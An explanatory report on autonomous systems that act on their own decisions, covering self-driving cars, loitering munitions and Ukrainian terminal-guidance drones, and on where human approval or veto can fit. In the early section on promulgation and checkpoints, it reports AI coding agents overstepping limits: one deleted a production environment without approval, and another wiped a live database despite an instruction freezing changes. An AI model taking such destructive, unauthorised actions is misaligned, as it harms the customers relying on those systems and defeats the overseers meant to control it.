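# AI systems that carry out their own decisions: self-driving cars, autonomous drone strikes and the case for human checkpoints

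## What does it mean for an AI system to issue a decision and carry it out?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems make a decision and then act on it with no person in between. Self-driving cars do this whenever they brake or change lanes. In some military drones, the software picks a target and the drone attacks it with explosives. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about when a person should check a decision before the system acts on it, how much good that check can do, and who is responsible for the harm when nobody checked.

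A self-driving car can issue a decision and carry it out so quickly that a passenger feels only one event. Suppose a self-driving taxi is moving down a street at night when its sensors detect a shape at the kerb. The software classifies the shape as a pedestrian about to step out and issues a decision to brake. The car slows only when a signal reaches the brakes a fraction of a second later. Because the decision and the braking are separate events, an engineer could put something between them, such as a second computer that checks the decision or a short delay.

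The Harpy NG, an Israeli drone that carries a warhead, can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. When its software classifies a signal as an enemy radar, that classification is the decision that the radar is a target, and the drone then dives and explodes. Its operators don't have to do anything after launching it. Here too the decision comes before the act, and a designer who wanted a person to be able to intervene between the two would have to include a radio link and a way to call off the dive.

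This report calls issuing a decision "promulgation" and carrying it out "enactment", though neither word has a settled technical meaning in writing on automation. Enactment here does not mean passing a law. In law, to promulgate a rule is to publish it, normally before anyone applies it. The people it affects then have time to find out what it requires, change their plans, complain, or ask a court to strike it down. When a system acts on its own decision at once, people don't have that time and learn of the decision only through its effects.

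Even a slow system can leave no interval between deciding and acting. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, describes an example in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The motor vehicle registry in Massachusetts used a program that compared the photographs in its database to find possible fraud. When two faces looked too similar, the program automatically issued letters revoking both drivers' licences. The letter that notified drivers also revoked their licences, so they could object only afterwards. A driver who wins an appeal can get the licence back, but nobody can reverse a drone strike, so the missing interval is far more serious there.

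### Who issues and who carries out

People and machines can divide the two steps in several ways. In the mildest arrangement, the machine issues a decision and a person carries it out. A navigation program selects a left turn, and the driver makes the turn or drives on if they see that the road is flooded. Similarly, targeting software can mark a vehicle on a screen and leave the firing to an operator.

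A person can also issue the decision and leave the machine to carry it out. A report on military autonomy by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of terminal guidance, in which a human operator selects a target and fires, and the munition steers itself onto that target. CNAS (2021) treats an attack as a chain of functions, which soldiers call the "kill chain". Machines can acquire and track possible targets, cue them to an operator, rank them, time the shot or guide the munition. The US military eventually fielded weapons that performed all of these functions autonomously. Because each function could be automated separately, there may have been no single step that looked like handing over the decision.

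The taxi, the Harpy and the licence program each issue a decision and carry it out, and there are now cases in ordinary software too. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe an incident in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon had assigned Kiro, its AI coding agent, to fix a defect in a live service. The agent deleted the whole production environment to rebuild it, without seeking approval or alerting an engineer, and the service was down for 13 hours for customers in mainland China. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but it had designed the rule for human engineers and had never extended it to changes made by agents.

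These are all verdicts on particular cases, unlike the general rules that designers fix in advance. Engineers at a car company may decide that the car should brake hard whenever the estimated chance of a collision passes some threshold. They may test that rule for months and get managers to approve it, but this doesn't settle what the shape at the kerb is. The software reaches a verdict only when it applies the rule to that night's sensor data, and the verdict can be wrong even when the rule is sound, for instance if the software mistakes a plastic bag for a child. Machine learning puts designers further from the verdict, because they choose training data and an objective and may never write the rule down. Medsker and Virmani object that what looks like a system's decision is always the result of human choices. That bears on who is to blame, but people still made those choices before the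 case arose.

### The stages of an automated decision

Research on automation offers a finer division. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out to give designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. Their model has four stages:

- acquiring information (the taxi's cameras and other sensors register the shape)
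- analysing it (the software classifies the shape as a pedestrian and predicts a step into the road)
- selecting a decision (of the options to brake, swerve or carry on, the software selects braking)
- implementing the action (the brakes engage)

The system has issued its decision by the end of the third stage and carries it out in the fourth, so a human checkpoint belongs between the two. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A drone may search for and classify targets on its own, leave a person to select the target, and then take over again for the final approach. Parasuraman and his co-authors also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Someone who used to drive now watches the car drive, which requires different skills.

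The phrase "in the loop" comes from a similar model. *Understanding "the Loop"* (Marra and McNeil, 2013) traces it to John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist who divided human decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. These stages match the engineers' four almost exactly. Boyd argued that some fighter pilots won dogfights because they went through this loop faster and more accurately than their opponents and disrupted their opponents' loops. This military origin matters for the argument over checkpoints because Boyd's theory implies that an enemy can exploit any pause for human approval.

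Marra and McNeil report that even defenders of these models concede that four stages are a gross oversimplification, since the stages overlap in time and feed back into one another. The taxi keeps observing while it brakes, and may revise its decision many times before it stops. Anyone who proposes that a person should approve "each decision" therefore has to say first whether that means every adjustment of the brakes, every manoeuvre, or the whole trip.

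In a talk that the IEET also published, Danaher classifies systems by how much humans are involved at each of four stages of a decision: sensing, processing, acting and learning from the result. At each stage a human may do the work alone (1), share it with an algorithm (2), supervise an algorithm (3) or leave it to the algorithm (4). This gives 256 possible systems, each with a code of four numbers. A Harpy whose makers study its past missions and improve it by hand would be [4, 4, 4, 1]. The navigation program that only advises has a 4 for processing and a 1 for acting.

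Danaher admits that "sharing" a task can mean many things. His category of supervision is a bigger problem here, because it covers both a person whose consent the system needs and a person who merely has some chance to step in. His processing stage also combines analysis with the choice of what to do, which Parasuraman and his co-authors keep separate. Still, the scheme shows why the steps before the final action matter. Danaher says he would worry much more about [1, 3, 1, 3], where algorithms do the analysing and learning under supervision, than about [3, 1, 3, 1], where they gather the data and carry out the action. In the first system, people still perform every act, but they have given up most of the thinking and, with it, some of their ability to understand what they are doing. If he is right, having a person carry out the action is weak protection when that person merely follows the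 machine's analysis.

### Approval, veto and positions around the loop

A human checkpoint is a point at which a person who did not issue the decision can approve it or stop it before it takes effect. Some checkpoints require the person's approval before the system acts, while others let the system act unless the person vetoes the decision. The difference matters when the person is distracted, overloaded or cut off by a failed radio link, because a system that needs approval then stops, while one that is subject only to a veto goes ahead. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished the two in the ten-level scale of automation they devised in 1978. At level five, a computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto.

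People can also exercise control before or after a system acts. A commander or a company can authorise the system in advance, deciding where, when and against what it may operate before switching it on. Someone can also review what the system did afterwards, and may compensate the victims, punish those at fault or change the software. Neither authorisation nor review is a checkpoint in the strict sense, because neither lets anyone stop a particular decision before it takes effect.

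| Form of control | When the person steps in | If the person does nothing | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | After the verdict, before the act | The act does not happen | In the loop |
| Veto | After the verdict, while there is still time to stop the act | The act goes ahead | On the loop |
| Authorisation in advance | Before there is any verdict | The system stays off | Out of the loop once the system is on |
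| Review afterwards | After the act | The result stands | Out of the loop |

Authorisation in advance still has serious defenders. Deveraux (2026), writing on policy for the US Department of War, argues that officials should stop fixating on what an operator can or cannot do after activating a lethal autonomous weapon. Instead, they should define what appropriate human judgement means throughout an engagement, so that commanders at each level know what they must settle before activation. This proposal relies heavily on foresight, because a commander who authorises a six-hour search of an area is judging a situation that will have changed by the time the weapon strikes.

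The table defines the loop positions more strictly than common usage does, and writers disagree about them. Danaher counts a system as in the loop if it needs some human input to work, and his examples include programming the algorithm. The Harpy is in the loop by that test, since somebody programmed it. Marra and McNeil complain that the debate relies on language too imprecise to analyse the differences that matter, and statutes that define an "automated decision" use different boundaries again. Defining the positions by the individual act is clearer. A person in the loop must approve the act, a person on the loop can stop it while watching, and a person out of the loop can do neither.

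What a machine can do does not necessarily determine whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, an article on teams of soldiers and machines, discusses a weapon that can engage and destroy targets without human supervision. But military doctrine requires a human to authorise engaging particular targets, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. If the doctrine changed, the crew could be on the loop or out of it with the same hardware.

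Level 4 driving automation, as defined by the standards body SAE International, means that the car does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of one city, and can bring itself to a safe stop without relying on a person to take over. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both definitions describe what the machine can do unaided, so either can apply even when a person is watching and able to stop it.

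A human checkpoint has to be able to stop the system. Medsker and Virmani describe a second coding agent, made by Replit, that wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives in 2025, despite explicit instructions to leave live data alone during a freeze on changes. The freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent still had permission to write to the live database. Withdrawing that permission would have prevented the deletion. Medsker and Virmani say real oversight requires a reviewer who knows why the system proposes an action and whether it can be undone, has time to think, and can refuse in a way the system cannot bypass. They say most current arrangements offer none of this.

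### What a checkpoint is for

A human checkpoint can catch errors, apply moral judgement, or make someone responsible for the decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) derive much the same purposes from the main objections to autonomous weapons. Critics say these weapons could not comply with the laws of war, such as the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, so human control must act as a fail-safe against violations. They also expect a gap in accountability, so human control must help make someone answerable. Finally, they hold that killing by machine offends human dignity, so a moral agent must be in control.

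A checkpoint can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A reviewer with half a second to press "approve" can hardly check anything, but her name still goes on the record. An officer may accept the machine's identification of a target and still refuse to fire because the attack, though lawful, seems cruel to him. He is then exercising moral judgment without correcting a classification error. For the self-driving taxi, most of the case for a checkpoint rests on catching errors, since hardly anyone thinks that braking for a pedestrian requires a moral agent. Whether a form of control is good enough therefore depends on its purpose. Review afterwards can't stop a mistaken strike, but it may do a good deal to establish who ordered it.

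In 2016 Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, listed human roles that overlap with this list: essential operator, moral agent and fail-safe. His report from that year, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), devotes a chapter to the human as fail-safe. He argues elsewhere, according to Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea for How We Can Avoid a Robopocalypse*, that automated systems are brittle because they cannot step outside their instructions and use common sense when circumstances change. The fail-safe and the moral agent match the first two purposes of a checkpoint. The essential operator matches neither, because that is someone the weapon cannot work without, such as a person who must steer it to the target, and better engineering can remove the need for one. Scharre does not list responsibility separately. There is reason to distinguish it from moral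 agency, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do, because a commander can be answerable for a strike on a target that she never considered.

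## Where can a person step in when a self-driving car decides?

A self-driving car can make and carry out hundreds of small decisions in a minute, most of them too fast for anyone to approve. Companies therefore have people step in where there is more time. Some cars have a driver who watches the road and can take over, and driverless taxis have remote staff who give guidance when the software's confidence is low. If nobody can help, the car has to stop on its own.

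### The driving cycle

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, examined the self-driving system of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The steps described in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), match the four stages that Parasuraman and his co-authors set out.

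Uber's staff first mapped each test route by driving it themselves with the sensors switched on. When the car later drove the route on its own, it scanned its surroundings with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a device on the roof that measures distance with laser light. The software combined these data to detect objects, work out their speed and heading, and classify each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where each object would go from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan and adjusted the steering and speed. The cycle repeated as new sensor data arrived.

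A mistake early in the cycle affects every later step. Uber's software treated most objects in the "other" class as stationary, and it discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's class. So it could detect a person for several seconds without determining that she was walking into the road.

Different systems run this cycle at different speeds. In the Uber car's log, some predictions changed after a tenth of a second, during which the car moved about two metres. If a person had to approve every revision, the requests could arrive faster than anyone could read them.

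Asking a person to approve only whole manoeuvres, such as braking for a pedestrian, would mean fewer requests, but the answers would still come too late. In an analysis that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, engineers at the consultancy Exponent used a typical reaction time of two to three seconds for a driver who meets an unexpected hazard at night. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 28 to 42 metres in that time. If it braked as hard as Uber's software allowed, it could stop from that speed in about 14 metres, so waiting for approval would make the stopping distance three or four times as long. For the same reason, designers have to settle any rule for unavoidable crashes in advance.

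Approval is more practical when the car can safely wait. If a lorry is blocking the lane and the car has stopped behind it, a person can take half a minute to confirm that the car may cross the centre line.

### A driver who watches the road

The driver's job depends on the level of automation. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch constantly. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the person must be available to take over when it prompts them. Companies that test more advanced systems often put an employee behind the wheel. All these people have a veto, because they can overrule the car but it carries on if they do nothing.

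The time drivers need to take back control from a self-driving car varies a great deal. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers resuming control. Drivers were faster on average when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration alerted them, and when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect. Where the average time was longer, the times also varied more.

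These averages are a poor guide to how much time a designer should allow. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a set of summer school slides by two members of the same team, points out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions come from the outliers. The team had also measured how quickly people took over, which doesn't show how well they then drove. And an ordinary driver may go months without an emergency, unlike a volunteer who has just practised one.

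### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with an operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
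|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes her class to "other" and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
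| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her.

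Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take control, but the system did not signal to her that the pause had begun. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits when the pause ended, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

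Uber had thus built in a one-second delay between the system's decision and its action, and relied on the operator to step in during that time. One second was too short for an operator who did not know the delay had started. About 19 minutes earlier, when the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, the same operator had taken three seconds to take control. The whole emergency lasted 1.2 seconds, so even an alert at its start would probably have come too late. But NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

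The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as one of the contributing causes. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the footage. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and NTSB investigators noted that people become less watchful as automation fails less often.

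A second automatic system might have done better than the human backup. The Volvo came with its own emergency brake, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo simulated how its brake would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's path. The brake avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports it. A standard Volvo in that test either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

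After the crash, Uber changed both the car's automatic braking and its human oversight. It kept Volvo's brake switched on, phased out the one-second pause and let its software brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. It also brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Remote assistants

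When a driverless taxi's software cannot proceed, or its confidence in how to proceed is low, it sends a request to a remote human assistant. The assistant explains what the car is facing, suggests a route or approves what the software proposes. The software continues to drive, and the assistant does not normally steer or brake. German law has a similar role called the technical supervisor.

Until 2026, the public knew little about the people who remotely assist self-driving cars. On 3 February, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven American companies to ask about these workers. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote assistants were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office published the companies' answers at the end of March in *Remote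 Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo disclosed the most about its staffing. It has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, and the company requires those assistants to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Only a separate team in the United States, which responds to crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car. Tesla said its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

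All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants step in. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a typical car needs help once a month or several times a day.

Markey's office also asked how long signals take to travel between the cars and the staff. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 for its American staff and 250 for those overseas, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts in a dangerous situation. This is a strong argument against remote driving, which research suggests can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds, but a weaker one against remote assistance, because cars generally stop before they ask for help. Markey's office concedes that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Waiting for an assistant to become free can take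 far longer than sending the signal.

Assistants can also be wrong. Every company told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but in an incident that the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked an American licence or saw outdated images, though neither explanation is established. The incident disproves the assurance that the software always rejects bad advice, but one case cannot show how often it fails to.

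### The fallback stop

A driverless car sometimes has to make itself safe without waiting for an answer, for instance after a crash or when its connection fails. It then tries to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over to the side of the road. Several companies told Markey that their cars do this if they cannot reach an assistant in time. The software still has to decide where to stop and whether it is safe to move there, and no person checks that decision.

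Cruise's software made that choice badly in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her 0.78 seconds after she landed, at nearly 19 mph (30 km/h), having begun to brake only a quarter of a second before impact. According to Exponent's analysis in Cruise's filing, a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

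The car stopped less than two seconds after the impact. Its software could have kept it there with an emergency stop. But the software had lost track of the woman's position and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over to the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching nearly 8 mph. It stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact because the software detected a rear wheel turning out of step with the others and treated this as a fault.

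Exponent's engineers concluded that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. A person at the wheel could hardly have prevented the first collision, but could easily have prevented the dragging. Preventing it required only understanding that someone might be under the car, not quick reflexes.

The role of Cruise's remote assistants is unclear. In notes for a meeting with the federal road safety regulator, a Cruise manager planned to explain that Remote Assistance had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which the car was designed to pull over. But Exponent attributes the error to the car's own software. A Cruise employee who later interviewed the assistants noted that one had seen the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, while another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel,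 the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, could not interview either of them. If the interview notes are accurate, the car completed the manoeuvre even though people were watching. The second movement ended within about seven seconds of the first stop, which left very little time to understand the images and intervene.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one of the state's reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers found that Cruise's staff had intended to rely on the full video to show the dragging. The staff did not mention it aloud, and in three of the meetings with officials a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing the video properly.

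### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes also asked a remote assistant to confirm that the car should go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation spiked. A backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

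According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

These confirmations were a form of approval, so a car that received no answer stayed where it was. That is a cautious default at a single junction on a normal day, but it works badly when one event makes many cars ask for help at once, because the queue grows just as the roads most need to stay clear. The stopped cars can also trap one another. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law. Staff may then need to free certain cars first, which is hard if the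 system treats each car as a separate case.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. Waymo's staffing figures support him, since about 70 assistants serve its whole fleet across several cities, and a problem in one large city could easily overwhelm them. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would be able to respond faster. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode shows that companies' use of remote assistance needs to be regulated.

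Waymo's main technical remedy is to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This removes part of a human checkpoint because the checkpoint caused harm. That may well be the right choice if the software handles dark junctions reliably. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that it does, because Waymo has not said how many an assistant had to confirm.

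### The safety record of driverless cars

Waymo has by far the most detailed published record. It counts "rider-only" miles, driven with no human driver on board. It reported 170.7 million of these miles up to December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how insurers should price coverage for self-driving cars.

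The peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers cover fewer miles. Kusano and colleagues (2024) examined 7.1 million rider-only miles and found that Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. Their 2025 follow-up in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

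Insurance claims offer a separate check. In a study of 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Older cars without modern safety equipment could skew that comparison, so the researchers also compared Waymo with newer cars that have driver assistance. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

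The two kinds of driver are harder to compare than it appears from these percentages. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated cars, including some that a human driver would never report to the police, so a raw count would make the automated cars look worse than they are. Kusano and colleagues corrected their human benchmark for unreported crashes, vehicle type and road type, but their result depends partly on how good those corrections are.

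Simpler counts can be misleading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the incidents in a public database by the miles that automated cars had driven in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The paper advises caution in comparing this with the similar national figure for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The database includes near misses and software faults, and some of its incidents happened outside California, while the mileage covers only that state.

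*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem of mileage by comparing how driverless cars' crashes and human drivers' crashes divide into types. It covers every company that files crash reports, including those that publish little about their mileage, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than people do. Its results agree with those of Kusano and colleagues on which types of crash driverless cars have reduced the most.

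Together, the studies provide good evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do in the places where Waymo operates. They provide much less evidence about other companies or about cities where Waymo has not yet driven. Much of the evidence also comes from Waymo's own reports of its crashes and miles, and a company can leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did in its meetings with regulators.

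Even a car that crashes less often than human drivers can make errors that an attentive person would not, such as driving on after hitting someone, so people may still have something to add. Crash statistics also leave out other harms, such as the 40-minute delay to an ambulance during the power cut. Waymo built its safety record with remote assistants on duty. As long as the companies refuse to say how often assistants step in, outsiders cannot work out how much of that record is due to the software alone.

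## Where can a person step in when an autonomous drone attacks?

An attack drone usually can't stop and wait for help the way a robotaxi can, because its battery is running down, people on the ground are shooting at it, and it may have lost its radio link. A person's best chance to stop an attack therefore comes before the drone begins its final approach. People still choose the targets in most drone attacks in Ukraine, but both armies are testing drones that make part of that choice on their own.

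### The targeting cycle

American military doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A human checkpoint belongs between "target" and "engage". Suppose a drone unit is looking for supply lorries behind the front line. It finds a lorry when something shows up on a camera, fixes it by working out what and where it is, and tracks it as it moves. At the "target" step, someone decides whether to attack, with which weapon, and whether the danger to civilians is acceptable. The unit then engages the lorry by striking it, and assesses the damage.

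| Step | Remote piloting | Terminal guidance | A weapon that searches for its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A person spots the lorry on video | A person spots the lorry on video | People choose an area and types of target before launch, and the software detects objects there |
| Fix | A person identifies and locates it | A person identifies and locates it | The software classifies and locates it |
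| Track | The pilot keeps it in view | The pilot keeps it in view, then the software takes over | The software keeps it in view |
| Target | A person decides to attack | A person decides to attack and locks the drone on to the lorry | The software selects the lorry because it matches a permitted type |
| Engage | The pilot steers until impact and can turn away | The software steers, and a person can call it off only if the link and the design allow it | The software steers, often with no link to anyone |
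| Assess | A person checks the video, often from another drone | A person checks the video, often from another drone | A person checks later, if anyone has pictures |

A pilot who picks a lorry and flies the drone into it can turn away at the last second if a child appears on the road. This is not a checkpoint in the strict sense, because the same person makes the decision and carries it out. Requiring a commander or navigator to confirm the target would add one.

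With a weapon that searches for its own target, people make all their choices before launch. They may choose carefully, but if the weapon strikes a lorry, nobody has looked at that lorry and decided to destroy it.

### A missile that finds its target after launch

For decades, air forces have used missiles that finish an attack on their own. Joseph Chapa, the US Air Force's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, uses the AMRAAM as his example in *How much human oversight of autonomous weapons is necessary* (Providence, 2024). This air-to-air missile entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot detects an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires the missile. The missile then flies to a predetermined volume of space, turns on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it.

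The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to fire at the target aircraft, but not if it covers only the missile's choice of course. Chapa complains that officials who promise to keep a human in the loop rarely say which loop they mean.

Others would give up the phrase altogether. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the US Department of Defense should stop judging AI by where a person is in relation to the loop, and instead ask how and to what extent people keep control. Deveraux draws a different lesson from Chapa's example, that a human is always in the loop because people design every weapon and decide when and where to use it. Every weapon would pass this test, as it would Danaher's.

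The pilot who fired the AMRAAM chose a particular aircraft. The missile could still go wrong, for instance if its radar found a different aircraft in the same space, but a person had decided which target it should attack. Someone who sends out a drone to attack any lorry on a stretch of road has not chosen a particular lorry. Asking who chose the target, and how specifically, avoids most of the confusion about whether a person is in the loop.

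### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian pilots often lose the signal just before impact, partly because Russian forces jam it. Many of their drones therefore have a "target lock". A person finds, selects and marks the target, and the drone's camera and software keep the drone on course if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now works as an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the system to Business Insider, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. A steep dive can also cut the link to the Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, by pointing its Starlink antenna away from the satellite.

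VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* retells a New York Times account of one such attack on Borysivka, a Russian-held village on the border. A Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses there, and jamming had defeated two attempts to hit them with ordinary drones. A pilot with the call sign Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter with terminal guidance, towards the buildings. His navigator, Bober, compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the target. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone dived. It lost contact with the crew near the ground but carried on, hit an outside wall and exploded. Another drone filmed the strike, but nobody established whether it hurt any soldiers.

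Bober's check was a working human checkpoint. A second person carried it out after the crew had picked the warehouse and before the drone attacked. Jamming could not prevent the check because it was finished by the time the link failed.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a similar system that a reporter watched outside Kyiv in October 2026. The drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, can take over for the last 500 metres of a flight. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving. A red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on, and the pilot let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosives, then flew itself to the car.

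At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot approves the attack based on the scene at the moment of the lock, but in those 18 seconds a soldier may try to surrender or a civilian may walk up to the vehicle. If the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack. The delay is still far shorter than with a searching weapon, which can strike hours after launch.

Reporting shows that terminal guidance works and that crews use it in combat, but it is much less clear how often it works. The Bumblebee's maker says the drone had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025. Technicians who work with such weapons call them brittle, limited and usually less accurate than drones with a human pilot, according to Весь Харьков's *"Хартія" отримує ШІ-дрони Bumblebee*, another summary of the New York Times's reporting. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR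 that a big enough advantage in AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but a test with one car on an empty road is far too little evidence for that number.

The company also says that its drones are safe because humans select the targets. Crews do use them that way now, but Azhnyuk himself says that this kind of software can navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a human. UNIAN's *Ми створили монстра* reports that many Ukrainian systems allowing human intervention are cheap enough for capable programmers anywhere to copy and modify. A checkpoint that exists only in the software may therefore be missing from the next version.

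### Drones that search for their own targets

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian investigators concluded that people had sent the drone to that petrol station but its software chose what to hit there. They believe it had been trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and never reached one. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

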